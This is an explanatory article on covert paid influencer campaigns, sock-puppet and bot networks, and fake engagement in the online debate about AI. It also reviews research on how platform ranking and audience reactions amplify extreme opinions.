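The links are much weaker evidence of who the clients were. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a political group linked to President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. Several campaigns served the interests of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI companies use, but a company can benefit from a campaign it didn't fund or know about.

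The most common messages attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke" or defended the Trump administration's policy on selling chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI. Urban Legend therefore seems to have carried both a post for a group that OpenAI's president helps to fund and articles attacking OpenAI. AI companies compete with one another, and some of the hidden persuasion is aimed at rivals, which people tend to miss when they talk about "the AI industry" buying opinion.

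Some of the articles were probably advertisements too. Trending Politics, a conservative news site, had filed four of its five promoted pieces as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus". Upward News, which sells advertisements written as editorials, published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and someone created the first Urban Legend link to it within two and a half hours. A reader who clicked from a paid post to a paid article could think that two independent people agreed.

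Eight thousand posts could have reached many people or very few, but because the firm pays by the click, it has a reason to drop influencers whose followers never click.

Without a trail of links, similar wording is often the only evidence investigators have. In January 2026 Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog group that publishes Model Republic, noticed that more than a dozen conservative influencers had posted suspiciously similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced chips out of China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, treats the resemblance as only a hint of co-ordination, which seems right because people on the same political side also copy each other's arguments without being paid.

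### Sponsors on both sides

Build American AI has also advertised openly for supporters, whom it misleadingly calls "grassroots" advocates. It claims to have more than 500,000 of them. Transformer found from Google's and Meta's advertising records that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on adverts asking people to sign up, or roughly a dollar for each advocate it claims. By the beginning of March 2026, people had seen the adverts 10 to 12 million times.

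Many of the names belong to real people, but it is hard to know what they thought they were supporting. One advert read "Congress must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation, but Build American AI drafted a letter for supporters to send to legislators asking them to remove unnecessary rules. Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival group Public First Action, dismissed the list as "vaporware", meaning a product that is publicised but doesn't exist. His group has its own interest, since its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

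Organisations that warn about AI also pay creators. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes several of them. ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. A video it paid an established creator to make with it drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored drew 1.8 million.

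An organisation with almost no audience of its own got more than three million views by paying two other people to speak for it. These are the clearest figures available on why sponsors do this.

The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, has funded 30 media projects and says on its application form that it plans to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, including Janet Oganah, who posts mainly about work and jobs. It required 60% of their output to deal with AI's effects on society. The creators could reach their own conclusions, but a fellowship can choose applicants who already agree with it.

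ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute discuss this spending publicly, and at least one of their partners openly disagrees with them. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us". The spending is therefore sponsorship rather than astroturfing, as long as each video tells viewers who paid for it. But a viewer who sees five warnings about AI in a week may not realise that the same few donors funded three of them.

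### Invented people

A fake account needs no paid influencer or existing audience. Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the AI debate. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI, while "John Doomer" posed as a frightening example of such a person. The John Doomer account called supporters of AI "assimilated", claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than a year away, and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their data centres' cooling. One post, which showed an assault rifle, appeared two weeks before somebody attacked Sam Altman's home. People associated with Leading the Future later blamed language like John Doomer's for the attack.

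The accounts worked as a pair. One supplied an example of how unhinged AI's critics were, and the other was there to ridicule them.

The evidence for who ordered the posts is weaker than some headlines suggest. The title of the Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states that the fund paid for the accounts, but the text describes them only as tied to people connected with it. According to the same newsletter, almost the only people who shared the posts were the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon and affiliates of the fund, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto. If so, "John Doomer" probably convinced few people that AI's critics were violent, because most of those who saw the posts already thought so.

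In a similar case, the Midas Project discovered that Build American AI was paying a contractor whose AI-generated "journalists" gathered damaging material on the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that a vendor had used the platform without the fund's knowledge and that the fund had dismissed the vendor. That may well be true, but working through an agency also gives a client a way to deny knowing what was done, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the denial is honest.

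A much bigger group of apparently fake accounts took Nvidia's side. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* describes more than 400 apparent sock puppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit that have posted thousands of times about AI and chips since November 2025. They opposed limits on chip exports, played down smuggling, attacked Anthropic and defended Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. They also targeted individuals, and dozens of them replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former national security official who wants tighter export rules.

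The profiles included a nurse's aide, a data scientist and a pencil artist, but several clues gave the accounts away. When the *Financial Times* published a damaging story about Huang, six of the accounts defended him in nearly the same words. Another clue was that one account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. X lists about 80% of the accounts as American, but for nearly all of those it warns that the location may be wrong, which suggests the operators used software to hide where they were.

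An honest person might show any one of these signs, since many people hide their location for privacy and many repeat a line they like. The combination is hard to explain innocently when it appears across hundreds of accounts. It is harder still to explain because the same accounts, supposedly run by nurse's aides and artists, were also promoting a militia in Sudan's civil war.

Johnston traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Nvidia told the Midas Project that it had only recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find out who was behind them. Nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for them. The network has worked for various clients, so someone probably did pay, and it could be anyone who gains when Nvidia sells more chips.

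Accounts with few followers can still find readers by replying to people who have many. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University study of a network of fake conservatives on X, found that the accounts mostly replied to other people's posts and never answered anyone who replied to them. The researchers plotted the network's daily output and the date of each account's first post, since unconnected people don't usually start posting in the same week. The pro-Nvidia accounts also used this tactic, replying to senators and congressmen. Such replies reach some real people, though most readers of a senator's post never scroll down to them.

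### Was the DeepSeek craze fake?

In January 2025 DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the app download charts and caused American shares to lose about a trillion dollars in value. Cyabra, a company that sells software for spotting fake accounts, examined 41,864 profiles that discussed DeepSeek between 21 January and 4 February and judged 3,388 of them to be fake. It concluded that a co-ordinated network had manufactured much of the excitement.

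The evidence that the accounts were co-ordinated is fairly good. Many of the profiles shared the same few pictures, posted at the same moment and used identical words of praise. Other parts of the argument are weaker. Cyabra links DeepSeek's rise to the fact that 44.7% of the fake profiles were created in 2024, but more than half were not, and the craze began in 2025. Cyabra also suggests that the Chinese government may have been involved, because the accounts behaved like earlier Chinese networks. That similarity is a reason to look further, but it falls well short of showing who ran the accounts.

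Another problem is that Cyabra's headline figure covers only X. Cyabra reports that fake profiles made up 15% of those discussing DeepSeek there, which it calls double the normal rate. Across all the platforms it studied, 3,388 of 41,864 profiles were fake, or about 8%, which is close to the normal rate implied by that comparison.

Cyabra says the fake profiles had "a massive impact", but its evidence on audience is thin. It counts 2,158 posts, which it describes as the total in one place and as a single day's output in another. The largest audience it mentions, 480,000 views, was for a genuine post on which fake profiles had commented. Some other networks of fake profiles used the hashtag to sell crypto tokens or advertise a competitor, not to promote DeepSeek. Fake praise may have added to the discussion, but many people were downloading the app and trying it, and the download charts suggest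 that most of the interest was real.

### The bots that nobody read

In 2026 two American companies announced that Chinese accounts had been trying to turn Americans against the data centres that AI runs on. OpenAI made the first announcement, in June. The people running the accounts had used ChatGPT to write their material, so OpenAI could see what they asked for. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), from late 2025 to early 2026 they asked for short comments and comic strips about data centres pushing up families' electricity bills, which accounts posing as ordinary Americans then posted. The operators also uploaded a document describing their aims and how to avoid detection.

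OpenAI thinks the people running the accounts probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. OpenAI called the operation "Data Center Bandwagon" and judged that it had little effect. It has since banned the accounts.

OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in making opposition to them look foreign. But claiming that the campaign had worked would have served that interest better, so OpenAI's conclusion that the campaign had little impact is easier to believe. The complaint about electricity prices was also partly true. TechSpot cites a Bloomberg analysis that found price rises of up to 267% in areas near data centres.

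X similarly announced in late August that its safety team had found a farm of about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate about American AI and energy policy". X's post did not name the accounts.

*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) describes how Darren Linvill, who co-directs a centre at Clemson that studies online disinformation, looked for the bots in Clemson's data from accounts that X has suspended. He searched for capacityauction, an obscure hashtag he had spotted in screenshots published by X. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts whose posts had no likes, shares or replies. He thinks X had probably suspended these accounts before they could gather followers. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he told Business Insider.

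Linvill may not have found all 200 accounts, because a search for one hashtag misses posts that don't use it. People also often read a post without reacting, so posts with no engagement may still have had readers. But X has not produced evidence of a larger audience, and its own announcement drew 3.2 million views, so far more people have probably read about the bots than have read their posts.

Some fake accounts do find a large audience, though a striking recent example concerns a trade war rather than data centres or chatbots. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used AI to alter videos of real influencers, changing their voices and lips to make them appear to discuss the trade war between the United States and Canada. Between August and mid-November 2026, the network posted 3,201 videos, which drew 22.1 million views, an average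 of nearly 7,000 each. Both platforms regularly show people videos from strangers, and the accounts used the faces of people who looked worth watching, whereas the data-centre accounts had links to local news about an electricity auction.

### What a fake crowd costs

Anyone can buy fake likes, views, comments and shares. Every year or so the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Latvia, buys some to test how well social media companies defend themselves. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest round, in autumn 2025, when researchers set up 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 posts on harmless subjects and ordered reactions from ten suppliers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 fake accounts.

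The study gives €252 as the cost of the fake reactions, but it gives the same figure for a separate test of advertisements, so the exact sum is uncertain. At that price, each fake reaction cost about a quarter of a cent. On X, €10 would buy 156,000 views. A fake account on Instagram or X cost about a cent.

The researchers then waited to see what the platforms would remove.

| Platform | Fake accounts gone after five weeks | Fake reactions still there after four weeks |
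|---|---|---|
| VKontakte (Russian) | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |

On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024, but the engagement those accounts had generated often remained. VKontakte removed nearly all of the accounts, yet most of the likes and views they had delivered stayed on the posts.

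User complaints did not help much. When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok cleaned up only the posts that the researchers pointed out.

A post with 156,000 fake views may have had no human readers, so large view counts are poor evidence that a message reached anyone. The researchers also bought advertising accounts, which let them pay the platforms to show posts to real users. For €130 they obtained 206,234 views but only 200 likes, as people scrolled past the adverts.

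Fake popularity doesn't prove that the person who looks popular paid for it. Most of the bots in the study are used mainly for crypto scams and commercial promotions, and the same accounts also followed Indian politicians and both critics and supporters of Donald Trump. Johnston has found bot accounts named Melanie, with pornographic profiles, boosting posts by groups that Leading the Future backs. This is embarrassing for the groups, but only evidence of payment would show that they hired the bots.

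The trade in fake engagement looks small by revenue. Investigators at Latvia's financial intelligence unit estimated that one supplier based in Russia took in about $265,000 over two years. But an order for tens of thousands of reactions costs a few hundred euros at most, so that income could still represent a very large number of fake reactions.

### Anger that pays

Some of the people who flood social media with opinions about AI don't care about AI. 404 Media found hundreds of Facebook pages with names like "Life in Texas" and "History of Wisconsin" that publish AI-generated pictures opposing data centres. A favourite shows a field where a farmer has supposedly mown a message refusing to give up an inch of land to a data centre. The pages adapt it for different states, adding bourbon and horses for Kentucky and a water tower that reads "Michigan" for Michigan. Many of the pictures got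 thousands of likes.

Nobody has identified the owners, who did not answer 404 Media's messages, but the scheme is familiar. Spammers produce large numbers of images, see which ones get reactions, and earn money from adverts and links. They used to make surreal religious pictures, but have moved on to data centres because Americans reliably dislike them.

These pages follow public opinion to make money from it, although they may also harden it. Some of their readers can tell that the posts are fake. "According to FB, every farmer in every state has done this," one wrote under the Kentucky picture.

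The spammers also distort true stories. Delsia Bare and her mother turned down $26 million for their farm in Kentucky, where a developer wanted to build a data centre. A page for fans of the University of Alabama's football team said the farm was in Alabama, changed its size and praised the women's "Alabama pride". That post got 56 likes. Another page got the other facts right but replaced the family with one that does not exist.

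### Calling real people fake

Once people know that some accounts are fake, they can easily dismiss opponents without answering them. In May 2026 the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary said he had traced opposition to his planned $70 billion data centre in Utah to groups that take Chinese money, and called it "an irrefutable fact". In June Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate what he described as a network of foreign actors led by the Chinese Communist Party. Leading Republicans on a House committee asked the FBI for a briefing on the same subject.

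President Trump went further in September, writing that "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" pleased only China. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that two days after Trump began his posts, the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, even at a demonstration, must notify the government or risk prosecution. The warning did not mention AI, but Klippenstein infers from its timing that opponents of AI were the target.

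Chinese operators did post against data centres, so these accusations have some basis, but they are very hard to defend as an explanation of public opinion. TechSpot reports that the share of Americans who oppose a data centre near their homes rose from 42% to 71% in nine months, and accounts that almost nobody read can't have caused that. Cotton's main example is instead a network of left-wing American organisations funded by Neville Roy Singham, a businessman living in Shanghai. That money could reach more people than the bots did, and it deserves the same scrutiny as Leading the Future's. Even so, the source of a campaign's funding doesn't change the electricity bills that protesters worry about.

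David Sacks has made a similar charge against people who warn that AI is dangerous. He claims that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" is behind the public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He is right that the cause is well funded. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it over the past decade. But if that money had created the public's distrust, people should share the donors' fear of extinction. The Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to human relationships.

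People who warn about AI make the same accusation in return. After Jacob Coxon's resignation thread, which had drawn 173 million views by late September, many posts attacked AI safety groups as a cult, a front for the left or a paid influence campaign. Johnston (2026) collected over 10,000 tweets for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* and found that much of the criticism came from accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future and similar groups.

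Johnston searched for particular lines of attack and then studied the dozens of accounts that pushed them hardest. This method could show that people with industry ties were among the most active critics, but not what share of all critics they made up. Most of the accounts belonged to people posting under their own names, whose connections anyone could look up. Johnston concedes that some of the most active critics have no known ties to the industry, and that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny too.

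## Why do extreme opinions travel further online than moderate ones?

Some of the fake accounts that investigators have caught posting about AI had almost no readers. But even if platforms removed every fake account, social media would still give a misleading picture of what people think of AI, because the honest people who post there aren't typical. This is selection bias, the error of judging all cases from ones that aren't typical. A surgeon would make the same mistake if she judged the dangers of cycling from the cyclists on her ward.

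Most users don't post their opinions, and readers react to only some of the posts they see. The platform's software uses those reactions (the likes, replies, shares and clicks that companies call engagement) to choose what other people see. Authors notice which of their posts did well and may write the next one accordingly.

ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) explains that most platforms earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, so they need to keep people engaged. Critics call this the attention economy, a market in which platforms and authors compete for people's limited attention and earn money from it. Authors benefit because a big following attracts paying sponsors.

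### A thousand imaginary users

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot and rate its usefulness from 1 (useless) to 5 (indispensable). Most have moderate opinions, but people who feel strongly are more likely to post, and their posts get three times as many views as moderate ones. Extreme opinions would therefore be overrepresented in what readers see.

| Rating | Users | Chance of posting | Posts | Views per post | Total views |
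|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 4% | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| 3 | 400 | 1% | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 4 | 200 | 4% | 8 | 100 | 800 |
| 5 | 100 | 10% | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |

A fifth of these users hold an extreme opinion, but they write half of the 40 posts and get 75% of the views. The people who chose 3 are the largest group, but their posts get 5% of the views. Anyone reading the posts would conclude that people either love the chatbot or hate it.

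The reader would still get the average right. Weighted by views, the average rating is 3, the same as among all 1,000 users, because the two ends cancel out. But if the people who chose 1 were twice as likely to post, the average that readers see would fall to about 2.5, although nobody had changed their mind. If a sponsor added twenty fake five-point posts, the average would rise from 3 to about 3.9 if each post got 300 views, and would stay at 3 if nobody saw them.

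Exaggerated disagreement therefore makes AI look better or worse than it is only if one extreme is more prominent than the other.

### Who posts

Online reviews are useful for studying who speaks up, because researchers can compare people who chose to review a product with people they asked to rate it. In *Overcoming the J-shaped Distribution of Product Reviews*, Hu, Zhang and Pavlou (2009) describe the usual pattern of Amazon ratings as a J, with many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings and very few in between. When they asked students to rate a music CD, the ratings clustered around the middle, whereas Amazon's reviews of the same CD clustered at the two extremes.

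Online reviews may overrepresent extreme opinions, especially positive ones, for two reasons. People with moderate opinions seldom bother to write a review. People also mostly buy things they expect to like, so those who would have hated a product usually don't buy or review it, which raises the average rating.

The same two forces probably affect opinions of AI, though not always in the same direction. Someone who pays for a chatbot subscription presumably expected to like it. An office worker whose employer has replaced a familiar program with an AI assistant did not choose it, and may be more eager to complain than a customer who could cancel.

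*The Polarity of Online Reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) covers more than 280 million reviews on 25 platforms and finds that ratings cluster at the extremes on most of them. People who write many reviews tend to give less extreme ratings than people who write few, which fits the idea that most customers only write a review when something delights or infuriates them.

A bookkeeper whose chatbot saves her an hour or two a week has little reason to post about it, because the gain, though real, makes a dull story. If the chatbot had sent a rude letter to her best client, she would have more reason to post.

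William Brady, who led a recent experiment on the network Bluesky, says that a small number of extreme users also produce a disproportionate share of the toxic posts on social media. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) quotes him but gives no figure for the share.

Commercial motives can affect who posts even when nobody hides their identity. Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, studied AI discussions in 26 education forums on Reddit. They noticed that marketers promoting their own software had written many of the posts comparing AI tools, often with phrases such as "I built an AI tool". Teachers who go there for advice on which tool to use will therefore read many posts by people selling one.

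### What readers react to

The best-known research on what people share online concerns moral and emotional language. For *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used word lists to count purely moral words, purely emotional words and words that are both, such as "hate", and then checked which tweets people had retweeted, allowing for factors such as the author's number of followers.

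Each extra moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, from 17% for same-sex marriage to 24% for climate change. On gun control and climate change, these words helped tweets spread more on the author's own political side than on the other.

Positive language sometimes spread further than negative language. On same-sex marriage, where the mood on Twitter was celebratory, each positive moral-emotional word was associated with nearly twice as many retweets, and each negative one with 13% fewer. Sad language reduced sharing on all three topics. Complaints about AI therefore need not spread further than praise. A jubilant post about a chatbot that diagnosed a child's illness could be shared as widely as a furious one about a chatbot that got the diagnosis wrong.

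Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced Brady's result from the original tweets but struggled to find it in six other collections of tweets, on subjects including Covid-19, Brexit and the #MeToo movement. Before they added any controls, moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two of the six. One of those two associations disappeared when they added the controls Brady had used.

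Burton and colleagues then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that tweets spread because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. Tweets with more of these letters spread further in four of the six collections, and in five of the six, counting the letters predicted sharing better than counting moral-emotional words did. They wanted to show how easily large social media datasets produce meaningless correlations.

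Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*. They published their method in advance, repeated the study on 849,266 tweets, and found a 15% increase in shares per word. They also pooled 27 studies from five independent laboratories and found an average increase of 12%, with a plausible range from 6% to 19%. At 12%, a post that would otherwise get 100 shares gets about 112 with one such word and about 140 with three.

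This makes it unlikely that the original finding was a fluke, though the original estimate was probably too high. It doesn't fully resolve Burton's objection, because pooling many correlations still gives a correlation. People who use heated words may differ in other ways from people who don't, and Twitter's software may have shown their tweets to more people. The effect also makes little practical difference to most authors, since at least 70% of the tweets in the 2017 study got no retweets.

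Naming a political opponent seems to increase sharing more than using heated words does. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, examined 2.7 million Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each reference to the other political side, such as a famous politician's name or a word like "left-wing", raised the odds of a share by 67% on average, about 6.7 times the effect of a moral-emotional word.

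For news outlets, the increase for each word about opponents ranged from 29% to 57%, depending on the outlets' politics and the platform. For members of Congress, it ranged from 58% to 180%, with the highest figure for Republicans on Twitter. When members named their own side on Twitter, people retweeted them less. Words about opponents also drew Facebook's "angry" reaction, especially on the pages of liberal outlets and politicians.

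Rathje and colleagues studied accounts whose followers mostly share the author's politics, and an audience like that wants to see attacks on the other party. The debate over AI has rival camps rather than two parties, and they have insulting names for each other, such as "doomer". If these names work as party labels do, a post mocking the other camp will spread further than one about whether the software saves time. Nobody in this line of research has tested this on posts about AI.

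The evidence on AI itself comes mostly from Yüce and colleagues, who analysed about 253,000 relevant posts and comments from November 2022 to April 2026. One program sorted these into 17 themes, and another scored each item from very negative to very positive. Posts on more negative themes tended to attract more comments, with a rank correlation of -0.72 between a theme's sentiment score and its comments per post. A value of -1 would mean that ranking the themes from most to least negative gave the same order as ranking them from most to fewest comments per post, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated.

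| Theme | Typical tone (-1 to +1) | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions to AI in the classroom | -0.61 | 37.5 |
| Catching and punishing students who use AI | -0.56 | 35.5 |
| AI replacing whole professions | -0.41 | 8.0 |
| Using AI for lesson plans, emails and study | +0.14 | 10.6 |
| Comparing AI tools | +0.17 | 4.7 |

The two themes at the bottom of the table, where people discuss most directly whether AI is useful to them, draw far fewer replies than the two at the top. The forums contain almost as much material about using AI for everyday work as emotional reactions to it, but emotional posts set off much longer arguments. The most popular post in the collection, with 22,888 upvotes, came from a teacher who recommended hiding white text in assignments to catch students who paste them into a chatbot.

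Posts about AI replacing whole professions are the exception, because they are gloomy but people don't argue about them much. Yüce and colleagues think the reason is immediacy, since someone has to answer an accusation of cheating but not a prediction about the future of work. If that's right, readers respond to what affects them personally, and negativity is partly a side effect.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on 17 themes, not thousands of independent posts. The tone scores also include the comments, so negative themes may provoke long quarrels, but long quarrels may also make a theme's score more negative. Nor does a negative tone necessarily mean scepticism about AI's abilities, since a teacher who is furious that half her class cheated with ChatGPT may think it works well.

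### What the software shows

Social media once showed people a chronological feed of the newest posts from the accounts they followed, and some platforms still offer one. Most people now see an engagement ranking, which orders posts by the reactions they are predicted to draw. In April 2023, for instance, Twitter's software estimated how likely a user was to react to a tweet in each of ten ways, including retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

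Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of Twitter's ranking in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. The users then judged all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

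Tweets in the ranked list were angrier than those in the chronological list by 0.47 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a typical ranked tweet would be angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones. Political tweets in the ranked list were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Reading them made people feel slightly worse about their opponents and very slightly better about their own side.

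People did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them. The software counts a reply, or two minutes spent looking at a post, as interest, even if the person replied or kept looking because the post was infuriating.

The ranked feed both adds posts by strangers and reorders the rest, so the audit can't show how much of the extra anger came from each change. It also covered only ten tweets per person on one platform.

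Because the platforms are secretive, Brady's team built its own feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders do that. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed imitated the engagement ranking of X and Facebook, one was chronological, and one was a redesign meant to limit the influence of extreme users.

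Before the election, the engagement feed showed people about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed, and after it nearly 80% more, according to Northwestern University. Because the researchers wrote the ranking software and randomly assigned people to it, their experiment is stronger evidence than the Twitter audit that the ranking caused the difference. However, Bluesky's users lean left and elections are unusually heated, so the effect may differ on other platforms or at other times.

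X's ranking also changes whose posts people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) compared the first 100 posts that several hundred American users saw in the ranked and chronological feeds in summer 2023. The median post had 933 likes in the ranked feed and 40 in the chronological feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one. Political activists' share was higher in the ranked feed, at 27% compared with 22%, and so was the share from entertainment accounts.

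A ranking that replaces news reports with posts from activists and entertainers will probably make it harder to find out what an AI product does. News reports tend to give more context than amateur posts, as Zhou and colleagues found for AI in health. Gauthier and colleagues did not look at AI posts separately, so the size of the effect on those posts is unknown.

Ranked feeds usually hold people's attention better than chronological ones, but perhaps not always. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses records of who retweeted whom to simulate a switch to a chronological feed. The simulated switch increased engagement in about a third of the months covered.

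Extreme voices can gain outsized attention even without personalised ranking. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated a simple platform without it, whose 500 users were AI characters, each given the age, politics and interests of a real person from an American survey. The characters could post, repost and follow one another. They still formed like-minded groups, a few accounts got most of the attention, and the most partisan characters got a disproportionate share of the followers and reposts.

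The cause was a feedback loop. People repost what provokes them, some of their followers discover and follow the original author, and that author's next post starts with a bigger audience. When Larooij and Törnberg switched the platform to a purely chronological feed, attention spread more evenly, but the advantage of extreme content grew.

The simulated users were language models playing partisans, and they may have exaggerated the roles. The simulation shows that reposting and following can be enough to favour extreme opinions, but not how much these actions contribute on a real platform. The Bluesky results suggest that ranking adds a good deal to the effect. It would still be a mistake to expect moderate opinions of AI to spread widely as soon as a platform turned off its ranking.

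### What authors learn

People can see within minutes how many likes their posts got. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether this teaches people to be angrier. They trained software to recognise moral outrage in tweets, meaning anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish someone. They ran the software on 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people.

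When Twitter users got twice as many likes and shares as usual for expressing outrage, they posted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day. The calculation allowed for how often people tweeted and for the likes their calmer tweets received, so the increase wasn't just encouraged people posting more of everything.

The effect is tiny. Brady's team argue that it could add up over time and across millions of users, and that it may be larger for public figures, whose likes can much more than double. But they also found that people who had been on Twitter longer responded less to new likes. Those users may have already learned what gets likes, or the effect may wear off.

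Since tweets alone can't prove cause and effect, the team also ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from their supposed new network. For half of them, nine of the twelve expressed outrage, and for the others none did. Everyone then played 30 rounds in which they chose either an outraged or a neutral political tweet to "post" and tried to collect as many likes as possible.

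In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average for all participants, who chose them increasingly often as the rounds went by. Those who had scrolled through an angry feed chose outrage much more often from the first round, before they had received any likes. So people learned both from their own rewards and by copying what seemed normal.

Participants had an incentive to collect likes, so the experiment shows that people can learn what earns likes, but not that they care enough about likes to change what they post in ordinary life. The second experiment rewarded neutral tweets in the calm network, and participants learned to post those too. Likes therefore teach people to post what their audience wants, whether or not that is anger.

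In the Bluesky experiment, an engagement feed showed people far more outrage for eight weeks but did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Perhaps eight weeks is too short, or perhaps seeing anger matters less than being rewarded for it. Either way, there is stronger evidence that readers and software favour heated posts than that they turn calm authors into angry ones.

Suppose someone who writes about software for a living posts a careful comparison of two AI tools and gets five likes. The next day she writes that one of them is a scam and gets 500. Even if she is no angrier than before, she may learn to write about scams more often and stop posting comparisons, and her followers will then see a more negative picture of AI than the one she holds.

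### Whether a different feed changes minds

In the biggest test so far of whether changing feeds changes opinions, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones for three months during the 2020 American election. These users saw noticeably different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and their dislike of the other side did not measurably change. If ranked feeds push extreme content, replacing them should have changed those attitudes.

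Two related experiments changed the Facebook feed in other ways. One showed people less from sources that shared their politics, and the other removed reshared posts. Neither reduced polarised opinions, according to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025). The researchers depended on Meta's cooperation, which Gauthier and colleagues list as a possible concern about such studies, along with the chance that a platform changes its software during the experiment without telling anyone.

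Gauthier's own experiment, run on X without the company's help, suggests another explanation. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment could compare switching the ranking on with switching it off.

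People who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative in their views on policy and current events. Of these people, 25% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable on every count the survey offered, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. Moving people off the ranked feed had no comparable effect, much as the views of Meta's users had not changed.

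Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the difference. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those users still see the activists' posts after switching to a chronological feed, so turning the ranking off doesn't undo its effect.

That explanation fits the data, but it isn't certain. The roughly 1,200 users who started on the chronological feed had deliberately avoided X's default, and they may differ in personality from other users. The effects are also small and reflect what one platform promoted in one summer. Neither switch between feeds changed affective polarisation.

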